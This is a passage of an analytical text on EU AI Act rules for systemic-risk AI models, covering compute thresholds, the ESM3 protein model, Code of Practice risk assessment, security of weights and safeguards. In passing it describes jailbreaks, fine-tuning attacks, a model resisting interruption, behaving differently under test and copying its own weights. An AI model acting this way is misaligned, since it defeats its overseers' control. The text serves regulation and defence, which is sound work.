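Compute also predicts ability reasonably well, which is why Epoch could estimate models' compute from their test scores. But the errors in those estimates show how loose the relationship is. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch's estimate from its scores was 2 × 10^25. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24, and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. Both models were below the threshold but scored like models above it. As training methods improve, developers can get more ability from the same compute, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold, even as more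 large models exceed it.

Reasoning models further weaken the relationship between training compute and capability, because part of their ability comes from computation at the time of use. Epoch did not apply its method to OpenAI's o1 for this reason.

A third difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, passing on some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. The computation used to produce those answers counts towards the smaller model's total, but it can be modest. Generating a trillion tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines as keeping smaller versions of a large model in the general-purpose category if the large one belongs there. This interpretation covers only the basic category, not the threshold for systemic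 risk, and a competitor's distilled model may not count as a "version" of the original.

Some critics object to the type of threshold as well as its level. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, regards thresholds based on a single measure as a major departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product works internally. The criticism is fair, but the Act's more neutral approach, classifying AI by its purpose, had already failed for general-purpose models.

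### Why the protein model ESM3 escapes

Compute is least useful as a measure of risk for a specialised model that could be dangerous in its own field. ESM3, made by the American company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. It handles a protein's sequence of building blocks, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies part of this information, such as half a sequence or keywords for the desired function, and the model fills in the rest. Such models could speed up the design of vaccines and medicines, but they could also help someone design a more harmful virus or toxin.

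In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning the agent into a weapon. Modest help at several steps can compound. If the steps are independent, raising the chance of success at each of those four from 50 to 60 percent roughly doubles the chance of completing all seven (1.2^4 ≈ 2.1).

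That calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much ESM3 helps. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation and acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real danger, partly because an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

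Even if the danger from ESM3 is real, the Act probably does not cover it. Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act, and ESM3's tasks all concern proteins. The Act does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within one field makes a model general-purpose. Its preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters, which favours including ESM3, but its examples of flexible models work with text, audio, images or video. The Commission's guidelines are less favourable to including ESM3, because it generates proteins rather than language, images or video. They also exclude models trained specifically for "physical systems".

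Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input or output that can support a designation. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. But the annex applies only to general-purpose models, so lawmakers could equally have meant the reference for a chatbot that also reads DNA.

Compute is another obstacle, and probably a larger one than Qureshi and colleagues believe. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, well above the 10^23 that the Commission looks for in a general-purpose model. But this version has 1.4 billion parameters, and they report 771 billion training tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training it would take only about 6.5 × 10^21. One pass through the same data takes about 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, so the published figure probably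 belongs to that version.

Only the smallest version is free to download. The larger ones are available through an online service with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could drop the language condition from its guidelines or accept broad ability within one field. If the compute figure for the smallest version is wrong, neither change would be enough for that version to be presumed general-purpose, even though outsiders can control it least.

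They consider three other remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 immediately, which they regard as the easiest short-term solution. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, though these do not currently list biological AI models.

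The amendment would take longest but seems the cleanest solution. If a model counted as general-purpose because it could do many tasks within one field, a versatile weather model might also need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, neither of which would make anyone safer. A rule for dangerous biological models could instead focus on who gets access to them and on testing them before release.

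### Five models and five criteria

To compare the possible criteria, imagine five models on the EU market:

- The hospital model used 10^24 FLOP. A small company made it, and 12,000 hospitals and clinics write discharge letters with it.
- The private model used 10^26 FLOP. A very large company lets only 300 engineers use it, and it is among the best at hacking.
- The old chatbot used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. It belongs to another very large company and has 60 million users, but newer models are far ahead of it.
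- The distilled model used 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A start-up trained it on a leading model's answers, and it hacks almost as well as the private model.
- The protein model used 10^24 FLOP. A small laboratory made it for a few thousand biologists.

The table shows which models would carry extra duties under each criterion. A model meets the user criterion if it has at least 10,000 business users, as in Annex XIII, or at least 45 million people using it, the figure in the Digital Services Act. The spending criterion is a hypothetical threshold of $1 billion a year on compute.

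| Model | Compute above 10^25 | Capability tests | Number of users | Company spending | Role in critical services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Private model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Old chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distilled model | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Protein model | No | Only if they cover biology | No | No | No |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what someone could do by misusing a model, and they are the only criterion here that would identify the distilled model. But somebody has to decide which models to test and for which abilities. A standard set of chatbot questions would miss the protein model.

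A threshold based on user numbers covers the hospital model if the regulator counts the right users. If a single medical device company bought access and built the tool for all 12,000 hospitals, the model might have only one registered business user. The count may also miss people who download a free model and run it on their own computers. Hacker and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act counts average monthly active users, which shows current use better than registrations do, but a model's provider may not be able to see that figure for products other companies build on the model.

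A spending threshold selects the same two models as the compute threshold. It covers everything a rich company develops, including small distilled models, without a separate estimate for each, but it can miss a fast-growing company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have left Anthropic out in 2023, although in early 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch places above the compute threshold.

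A model's role in critical services is the criterion closest to systemic risk in finance, but the hardest to apply. The regulator would need to know which model each hospital's or bank's software uses and how quickly the institution could switch to another. A developer might also acquire new duties because of decisions its customers made, perhaps without its knowledge.

A regulator could use compute or spending to decide which companies must test their models, and the test results to decide which models carry the full duties. This would free the old chatbot from the full duties, but it would still miss the distilled model unless the regulator could also order tests of smaller models that perform unusually well. The hospital model needs different treatment because the danger comes from hospitals' dependence on it. Testing whether it can help with nerve agents would do little for patients,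 who would gain more from a second supplier that hospitals could switch to and a duty to quickly report missing drug warnings.

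## Continuous risk analysis

The AI Act presumes that company A's model poses a systemic risk, so A must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, which A can sign to help show that it complies, mostly sets out a procedure for deciding this. A has to look for dangers, test for them, set its own limits in advance, and explain to the AI Office why it considers the model safe enough to sell.

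### Why regulate the process

A regulator can set a standard for car brakes because everyone agrees what brakes are for and an inspector can measure the stopping distance. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare general-purpose models to a Swiss army knife and argue that the usual kinds of regulation fit such a tool badly.

Fixed rules about how a company must design its product require more knowledge than any regulator has, since these models often surprise even their developers. A simple rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and such a ban can stop developers from finding out whether it does.

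Performance standards set a result and let the company choose the method. They suit a tool with one function if someone can measure the result. Coglianese and Crum describe a restaurant that uses a model to take orders. If the same model starts answering questions about allergies, a wrong answer could kill a customer, and a standard for taking orders would not cover that risk. Requiring companies to publish test results raises the same problem, because someone must first decide what to test. Companies may also learn to score well without reducing the danger.

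Liability needs less foresight, since a court decides who pays after the harm has happened. But if a hospital letter left out a drug warning, the patient might have to work out whether to sue the model's developer, the company that built the tool or the doctor who signed the letter, and then prove what caused the injury. The threat of a lawsuit still encourages care, though less when nobody can predict the outcome, and compensation for a pandemic would come far too late.

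Coglianese and Crum therefore favour management-based regulation. The law requires each firm to draw up a plan for finding and controlling the risks of its own product, carry out the plan, check the results and revise it. The regulator supervises how the firm does this. Governments already regulate food safety, toxic pollution and chemical plants this way, because factories differ too much for one set of detailed rules to suit them all. Fixed rules can still cover well-understood dangers. For example, a regulator could require chatbots to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves.

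Coglianese and Crum accept that, without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions" and write plans that change nothing. They propose audits by regulators or other outsiders, with rules about what information the auditors can see. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have helped to prevent a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her in the dark but could not identify her as a pedestrian. A reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night.

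There is also evidence that planning rules can work. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and food-borne illness decreased after similar rules for food producers. These results are encouraging, but they concern harms that researchers can measure every year, whereas nobody can count the engineered viruses that a safety plan prevented. An auditor can check whether an AI company carried out its plan, but will find it much harder to judge whether the plan was any good.

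The argument also depends on firms' incentives. Coglianese and Crum think firms usually understand their products' dangers better than regulators do, "assuming they have the right incentives". That is a large assumption for systemic risk, judging by Schwarcz's argument about financial firms.

### The Safety and Security Framework

The Code applies management-based regulation in some detail. A provider that signs it must first write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that covers all its systemic-risk models. A's Framework would have to include:

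- the points at which A will run quick tests, such as a certain amount of training compute or the addition of a new tool
- the risk tiers A will use, why it chose them, and the safeguards each one requires
- forecasts of when A's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far
- the people responsible for assessing and reducing the risks
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to go ahead.

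A must complete the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, and at least two weeks before release. Since companies may have to notify the Commission before they have a working model, A may need to set its limits before it knows what the model can do. Setting limits early is useful because a company that has already seen the test results can choose limits its model meets.

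The European Commission's Code also describes how a company can divide responsibility for risk. A board committee oversees risk management, and executives in charge of research or products answer for the risks those activities create. An executive with no responsibility for either monitors how well they manage those risks. Companies can choose another suitable arrangement. The Code also lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These provisions partly address the paperwork objection, since a risk analysis matters more if somebody senior has a reason to defend it.

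Companies can start from a template. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what a developer might write. It draws mainly on the Code and has sample wording and sections for the company to fill in, though METR cautions that it may not meet every requirement. Such a template could save a small company a lot of work, but it would also make it easier to produce a respectable document without much thought.

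### Identifying risks and imagining how they could happen

Suppose A's model has been on the market since 1 February. It accepts text and images and replies in text. A now wants to let it hold spoken conversations and control a computer. These new functions would probably undermine A's earlier reasons for considering the model safe. If so, the Code requires a new full assessment before customers can use them.

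The assessment begins with a list of risks. Four of them are compulsory for every systemic-risk model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause or more damaging, for example by helping people who lack the usual training.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding weaknesses in software and writing programs to exploit them.
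- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

A must also consider other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. A can then drop any risk that does not fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. This could exclude serious dangers that come mainly from how widely a model is used, such as one error repeated in thousands of hospitals.

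To judge the remaining candidates, A looks at features that tend to make a risk systemic. The harm might happen too fast for safeguards to respond, set off other harms, or be hard to reverse, or a few people might be able to cause disproportionate damage. The Code also lists possible sources of risk. The 14 capabilities it lists include both of A's planned additions, handling several modalities and using a computer. The list also covers tendencies such as bias, false statements and collusion with other models, and circumstances such as the number of users.

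A must then write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm. The Code lets providers decide how many scenarios they need and how detailed to make them. A might write these four and plan a test for each:

| Risk | Scenario with the new functions | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | The model talks a novice through dangerous laboratory work while looking at photographs of it | Give novices a harmless task of similar difficulty, and compare those who have the model with those who have only a search engine |
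| Loss of control | During a long task, the model changes the computer's settings so that staff cannot interrupt it | Run the model on an isolated computer and tell it to stop |
| Cyber offence | The model uses stolen passwords to move through a company's network | Let it attack a simulated network |
| Harmful manipulation | Thousands of copies telephone voters and argue with each of them | Compare people's opinions before and after spoken and written conversations |

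The scenarios show why A cannot simply reuse its old results. The large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, measured the effect of written conversations. A human-sounding voice might be more persuasive, or people might hang up on it. A model that previously could only explain how to break into a network may also fail when it has to carry out the attack, so the new functions could be less dangerous than A fears.

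### Testing the model and estimating the risk

A provider starts with evidence that doesn't depend on its own model, such as research papers, records of past incidents, interviews with experts, and comparisons with other models on the market. This evidence helps it decide what to test. For example, a study showing that criminals increasingly use cloned voices would be a reason to spend more time testing for telephone fraud risks.

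The Code requires evaluations in the modalities relevant to each risk. If the model refuses a typed request for help with a weapon, the provider still has to find out whether it refuses the same request in speech. Providers can use question sets, ask experts to try to make the model misbehave, run simulations, or measure how much the model helps people with a task. They must also include some open-ended testing, because a fixed list of questions can reveal only the problems its writers thought of.

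The evaluations must meet three scientific standards. The results must be accurate for the test itself, which requires enough attempts and no test questions in the training data. They must also indicate how the model behaves outside the test. Results from a simulated company with no security staff, for example, may be a poor guide to attacks on a real bank. Other researchers must be able to repeat the work and get consistent results. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, so providers must use the best available methods to reduce that risk.

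The Code requires A to give its testers enough time, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The testers also need adequate access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If A tested only the finished product, it could not tell whether the model was unable to plan an attack or merely refused to, and someone may find a way around a refusal.

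Independent outsiders must normally test the model too. A company can go ahead without them if it cannot find anyone qualified after a proper search, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty. The exception is understandable, since few people can test for both advanced hacking and biological weapons, but a company in a hurry could use it to avoid outside testing.

Next, A has to trace the steps by which the model could cause harm, and estimate the probability and severity of each risk. It can express the result in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers, which can look more exact than they are. If A puts the yearly probability of a major voice fraud at 1 to 5 percent, and the damage at €100 million to €1 billion, the expected annual loss is between €1 million and €50 million. The highest estimate is fifty times the lowest, though neither of A's original ranges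 looks especially wide.

A company can use records of past fraud to estimate how often it occurs, but for an attack with an engineered virus, A would have to rely heavily on expert judgement. A written estimate is still useful because others can see and challenge its assumptions, but it would be a mistake to treat it like a bank's forecast of how many customers will fail to repay a loan.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

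A compares its results with the risk tiers in its Framework. The tiers must describe what the model can do, and A must be able to measure whether the model has reached them. Each set of tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached. Providers must use tiers for the four named risks, but they can use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

For cyber offence, A might use these:

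- **Tier 1:** the model makes experienced hackers noticeably faster.
- **Tier 2:** it can break into a simulated small company without human help.
- **Tier 3:** it can do the same to a simulated bank with good defences.

A must allow a safety margin, because its testers may not have brought out the model's full ability and its safeguards may fail. For instance, if tier 2 formally begins when the model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, A might treat the model as having reached tier 2 at 10 percent. The margin should also account for customers who give the model more computation than A's testers did.

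A can still release a model that reaches a tier if it has the corresponding safeguards in place and shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the model reaches tier 2 when it can control a computer, while its spoken conversations raise no comparable concern. A could release the voice function and offer computer control only to customers it has checked. If that were not enough, it would have to hold back computer control, add other safeguards and repeat the assessment. For a model already on the market, possible measures include withdrawing or recalling it.

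The decision therefore depends on what A considers acceptable. The Code requires A to justify its criteria but does not set a maximum probability of disaster, so two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. This is probably the weakest part of the arrangement, since the company that chooses the limit also profits from the release. Writing the limit down in advance provides some discipline, because if A later raises it, A must record how and why in a log of changes and give the new version to the AI Office.

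Competition makes this discipline harder to maintain. Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model and the company is deciding whether to advance its own. The Code's signatories discussed these clauses with the AI Office on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

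A marginal-risk clause has some logic. If anyone can already use a rival's model to attack a bank, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. But the second release still matters if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model, because attackers can switch to the second. It also gives a third company the same excuse to release its own. Each release might then add only a little risk, while the industry as a whole moved well beyond the limits its members had set for themselves.

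### Forecasting the next tier

In the Framework, A must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. A can give a range of dates or a probability for each period, and must explain its assumptions. The forecast matters because safeguards take time to build. If A thinks there is an even chance of reaching tier 3 within nine months, and the necessary security work takes a year, A needs to begin now or be prepared to delay the model.

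Companies can take into account forecasts they have produced with other providers. A joint forecast could draw on more evidence than any one company has, and might be less sensitive to one research team's optimism. But it could also hide disagreement. If four companies expect tier 3 in six months and a fifth expects it in five years, the average is about 17 months, which none of them expects. The AI Office would learn more from the separate estimates and the reasons for them.

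Forecasts can also be a modest check on how well the company understands its own models. If A repeatedly reaches tiers a year earlier than it predicted, its next prediction deserves less trust, and perhaps so does its judgement of how large a safety margin it needs.

### The Model Report

A explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The European Commission's Code requires the report to describe the model, give the results of the risk analysis, and explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. A must also state the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. For example, A might write that its reasons assume nobody can get the model to use stolen passwords and customers cannot leave it in control of a computer overnight. If either assumption later fails, A knows it has to reassess the risks.

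The Model Report must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and an outline of how A plans to develop the model over the next six months. For each relevant evaluation, A must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of test inputs and the model's outputs. Random selection prevents A from picking only flattering examples, but five are too few to show much about rare failures. If the model did something dangerous in 1 percent of attempts, a sample of five would have only about a 5 percent chance of including such a case (1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

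A has to update the Model Report if it has good reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that A itself listed has come about.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- Customers are using the model in materially different ways or building it into different products.
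- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New research suggests that A's tests or conclusions were materially wrong.

Other reviews fall due on a schedule:

| Document or review | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Framework sent to the AI Office | Within five business days of its approval inside the company |
| Review of the Framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt that it is adequate or that the company is following it |
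| First Model Report | By the day of release, though the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report |
| Update after a deliberate change to the model | Before the changed model is available to customers |
| Update for another reason | Within a reasonable time after the company learns of it |
| Regular update for the company's most capable models | At least every six months |

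For A's model, released on 1 February, the first regular update would be due by 1 August. A could skip it if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools had not changed since the last report, or if A planned to release a more capable model within a month. To launch voice and computer control on 1 October, A would have to finish the new assessment and update the Model Report before that date.

Changes made by other companies are harder to detect. When company D connects the same model to its email and bank account, A has not deliberately changed anything and may not know about the connection. A's duty to update its report begins only when it learns of a use that seriously weakens its case. How quickly it learns depends largely on the data it gathers after release.

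The Code also requires less work for models that are no more dangerous than one the company already understands. Suppose A makes a smaller, cheaper version of its model. If that version scores no higher on relevant tests, raises no materially different scenarios and has no other known feature that would increase the risk, A can treat it as "similarly safe or safer". A then doesn't need outside evaluators or regular six-monthly updates for that version. A could not use this exemption for the version with voice and computer control, because that version raises new scenarios.

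Letting a new model qualify as safe by comparison with an older one avoids pointless repetition, but the comparison is less reliable than it seems because the older model may never have been assessed under the Code. The older model need not have passed the full assessment if it was already on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. The company must still know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

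### How well public tests cover the listed risks

All this analysis depends on tests that measure the right things. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether widely used public benchmarks do so. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks on subjects such as general knowledge, reasoning, social bias and common misconceptions. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide which of the Code's listed capabilities and tendencies each question tested.

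More than half of the questions tested whether a model makes things up. The coverage of capabilities was much thinner:

| Capability | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Handling several modalities | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
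| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The figure for modalities is also less reassuring than it seems, because most of those questions only described something visual in words, such as a geometrical diagram. A would learn almost nothing from them about how its model responds to a human voice, and only a few of the other questions would help A judge computer control.

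Prandi and colleagues also grouped the results under the four risks named in the Code. They found that 88 percent of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation, compared with less than 2 percent for each of the other three. But most of the questions counted under manipulation were about false statements and social bias, and a model can get a fact wrong without manipulating anyone. Only 642 questions, or about 0.3 percent, tested manipulation, persuasion or deception directly, so the benchmarks may be nearly as weak on this risk as on the others.

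The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Gemini's labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. But if only 17 questions in the whole collection concern weapons, the sample probably contained none of them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well Gemini recognises rare kinds of question. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain. This is plausible for dangers like evading oversight, since school-style questions seldom test them.

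The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, confidential evaluations by specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and SecureBio, a biology test that their own survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their list of capabilities also omits one of the Code's 14, the ability to cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights. The results show that six popular benchmarks cannot support a company's claim to have assessed all its systemic risks, but companies may test for those risks in other ways.

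Better tests do exist for some of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has let models attack simulated networks, which is a far more informative test of hacking than 31 written questions. Prandi and colleagues recommend more interactive tests like this, especially for autonomy and loss of control, and want regulators to consider several types of evidence together.

Public tests would help auditors compare companies. But published questions often end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. A detailed public test of weapons knowledge could also help the people it was meant to guard against. For the most dangerous capabilities, the AI Office will probably have to judge companies by tests that most outside researchers cannot see or repeat.

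## Safeguards, monitoring after release and incident reports

Company A's tests show that its model reaches tier 2 for cyber offence once it can control a computer, so A needs safeguards before it can sell that function. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, they must also secure the model, and the physical equipment behind it, adequately against cyberattacks. Nearly all the detail on these duties is in the Code of Practice.

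Under *Article 55*, a provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. A signatory can rely on the Code to argue that it complies, but the Commission could still disagree. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, states that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

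A can change the model itself by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. It can also add safeguards around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. A can offer computer control only to customers it has checked, then widen access as it learns how people use it. The European Commission's Code gives all of these as examples and leaves the choice to the provider. It also mentions newer ideas, such as ways for AI agents to identify themselves to one another.

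The safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them. In a jailbreak, someone words a request in a way that bypasses the model's safety training. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model a little further to undo its refusals. A has to test whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to weaken.

Several layers of safeguards protect better than one, though probably less well than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose the model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests and a filter stops 90 percent of the rest. If the two fail independently, 0.5 percent of dangerous requests get through, or 5,000 in a million. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter, especially if the filter is itself a language model. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes,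 which is a reason to test the layers together.

Safeguards also have drawbacks. A model that refuses every question about viruses is useless to a vaccine researcher. The Code encourages companies to develop more precise methods, but states that these take more work. A safeguard can even hide the problem it was meant to solve. In the Code's example, training a model on samples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot. A company must describe such limitations in its Model Report.

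### Protecting the weights against theft

Filters and customer checks don't stop someone who has stolen the model's weights, because the thief can run the model on other computers and train it not to refuse requests. The Code therefore requires A to decide which attackers it must be able to keep out and to protect the weights against them.

At a minimum, A must plan for an attack by an outside group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals. The group would spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and would already have major cyberattack tools but no access to A's network. A must also plan for insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies and the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights to another computer.

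The minimum does not expressly include a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more than €1 million. A has to plan for such an attacker only if it expects one, given what its models can do. A company with one of the world's best hacking models would struggle to argue that no government would target it.

The Code requires A to keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage, and review who has access at least every six months. A must also run models in isolated environments and check training data for signs of tampering. Limiting how fast data can leave the system gives the security team time to notice a theft. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection allows 50 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 40 days to copy them. A can replace a measure listed in the Code with another that achieves the same aim, but must explain why in the Model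 Report.

A model is exempt from these security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, since few people would steal a model worse than one they can get for free. As downloadable models improve, more commercial models will qualify. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that is worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at hacking.

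### Who answers for the risk inside the company

A safeguard can lapse if nobody in particular has to maintain it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which came out on 28 October, examines how companies should divide this work. It concentrates on the Code's four responsibilities, where it sees the greatest need for clarification, and offers a checklist that draws partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. At A, the division might look like this:

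| Responsibility | Task | Who might hold it at A |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | The heads of research and product |
| Risk support and monitoring | Help with risk management and check it, including through risk assessments | A chief risk officer who runs neither research nor products |
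| Risk assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Suppose the head of product wants to launch computer control on 1 October, but the chief risk officer thinks the customer checks are too weak. The head of product has to manage the danger but also meet sales targets, and so has more reason than the chief risk officer to favour the launch. Internal audit can later verify whether the company carried out the checks it described.

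The Code also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team cannot run long tests if the product teams are using all the chips. Small companies can have one board member in place of a committee.

However, the Code does not give the chief risk officer a veto, so the chief executive could still approve the launch. A must describe in the Model Report how it made the decision, which gives the AI Office a chance to ask about any disagreement, but this is a fairly weak protection if the launch has already happened.

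### What 76 experts thought would work

There is little direct evidence on which safeguards reduce systemic risk. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) instead asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; and harmful bias and discrimination.

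The researchers singled out eight measures, based on how many experts thought each would work and how many put it in their top ten. For each measure, the table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks and compares it with the Code, which the Commission published eight months later.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work | Position in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Reports to the authorities are compulsory |
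| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Compulsory |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Outside testing is compulsory, with exceptions |
| Outside review of the company's testing methods | 63–83% | No separate requirement |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | One sign of a healthy risk culture, alongside separate EU law |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% | Clear responsibilities are compulsory, in a form that suits the company |
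| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% | The company sets its own limits |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | An example that companies can choose |

The Code thus adopts much of what the experts favoured, with the important exception of limits set by an outsider.

The survey is weak evidence of how well the measures work in practice. It was based on the assumptions that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would supervise them. Only 7.9 percent of the experts, or six people, worked in industry. At least 91 percent considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, but engineers who had to build them might be less confident. Uuk and colleagues call for evidence on whether the measures work.

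### The ban on fake intimate images and child abuse material

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, so providers no longer set the limit for this kind of harm. The EU added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, citing the spread of "nudification" apps, which generate fake nudes. Hacker and colleagues gave these apps as an example of a serious harm outside the Act's definition of systemic risk.

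A company breaks the law if it offers a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. But the ban also reaches general systems that meet both of these conditions:

- The system's design or abilities make the output foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical changes.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

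Suppose a company sells a general image editor for holiday photographs. If users can repeatedly undress a colleague in a photo by typing a short request, and the company has no filter to stop them, the ban applies even though the advertising never mentions nudity. If the company has good filters and a user defeats them by extensively retraining the model, the company has probably not broken the ban, but it must still respond to reports of misuse where it reasonably can.

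The preamble to the amendment mentions safeguards such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering images and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of producing it. A single failure therefore does not prove that a provider broke the law.

The ban on intimate images covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person. It excludes cartoons, and edits that don't expose more of the body, such as brightening an existing picture. Explicit consent makes an intimate image lawful but is no defence for child abuse material. National law may permit some work with that material, for example by police or people testing a system's safeguards.

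A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to produce the forbidden material. A newspaper that edits landscapes with a program that lacks adequate safeguards does not break the ban, even if the program's provider does. The Act does not count people who use AI privately as deployers, so someone who makes such an image at home probably falls outside the ban, but may still commit a crime under national law.

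The ban and the duty to manage systemic risk differ in several ways:

| Point | The ban | The duty to manage systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Any AI system, however small | Systemic-risk models |
| The harm | Lawmakers have named it | The provider identifies it, though the Code names four risks |
| The limit | Lawmakers have set it | The provider sets it and explains it to the AI Office |
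| Scale | No minimum number of victims | The risk must be systemic |
| Users | Deployers can break the ban too | Only the model's provider has the duty |

A provider of a banned system cannot defend it by arguing that its other functions are useful. For general systems, though, a ban differs less from systemic-risk rules than the word "ban" suggests, because somebody still has to decide whether safeguards were reasonable and adequate, much as A has to decide whether its cyber safeguards are good enough. The main difference is that under a ban, an authority can judge that decision against a fixed aim without first showing that the harm is systemic.

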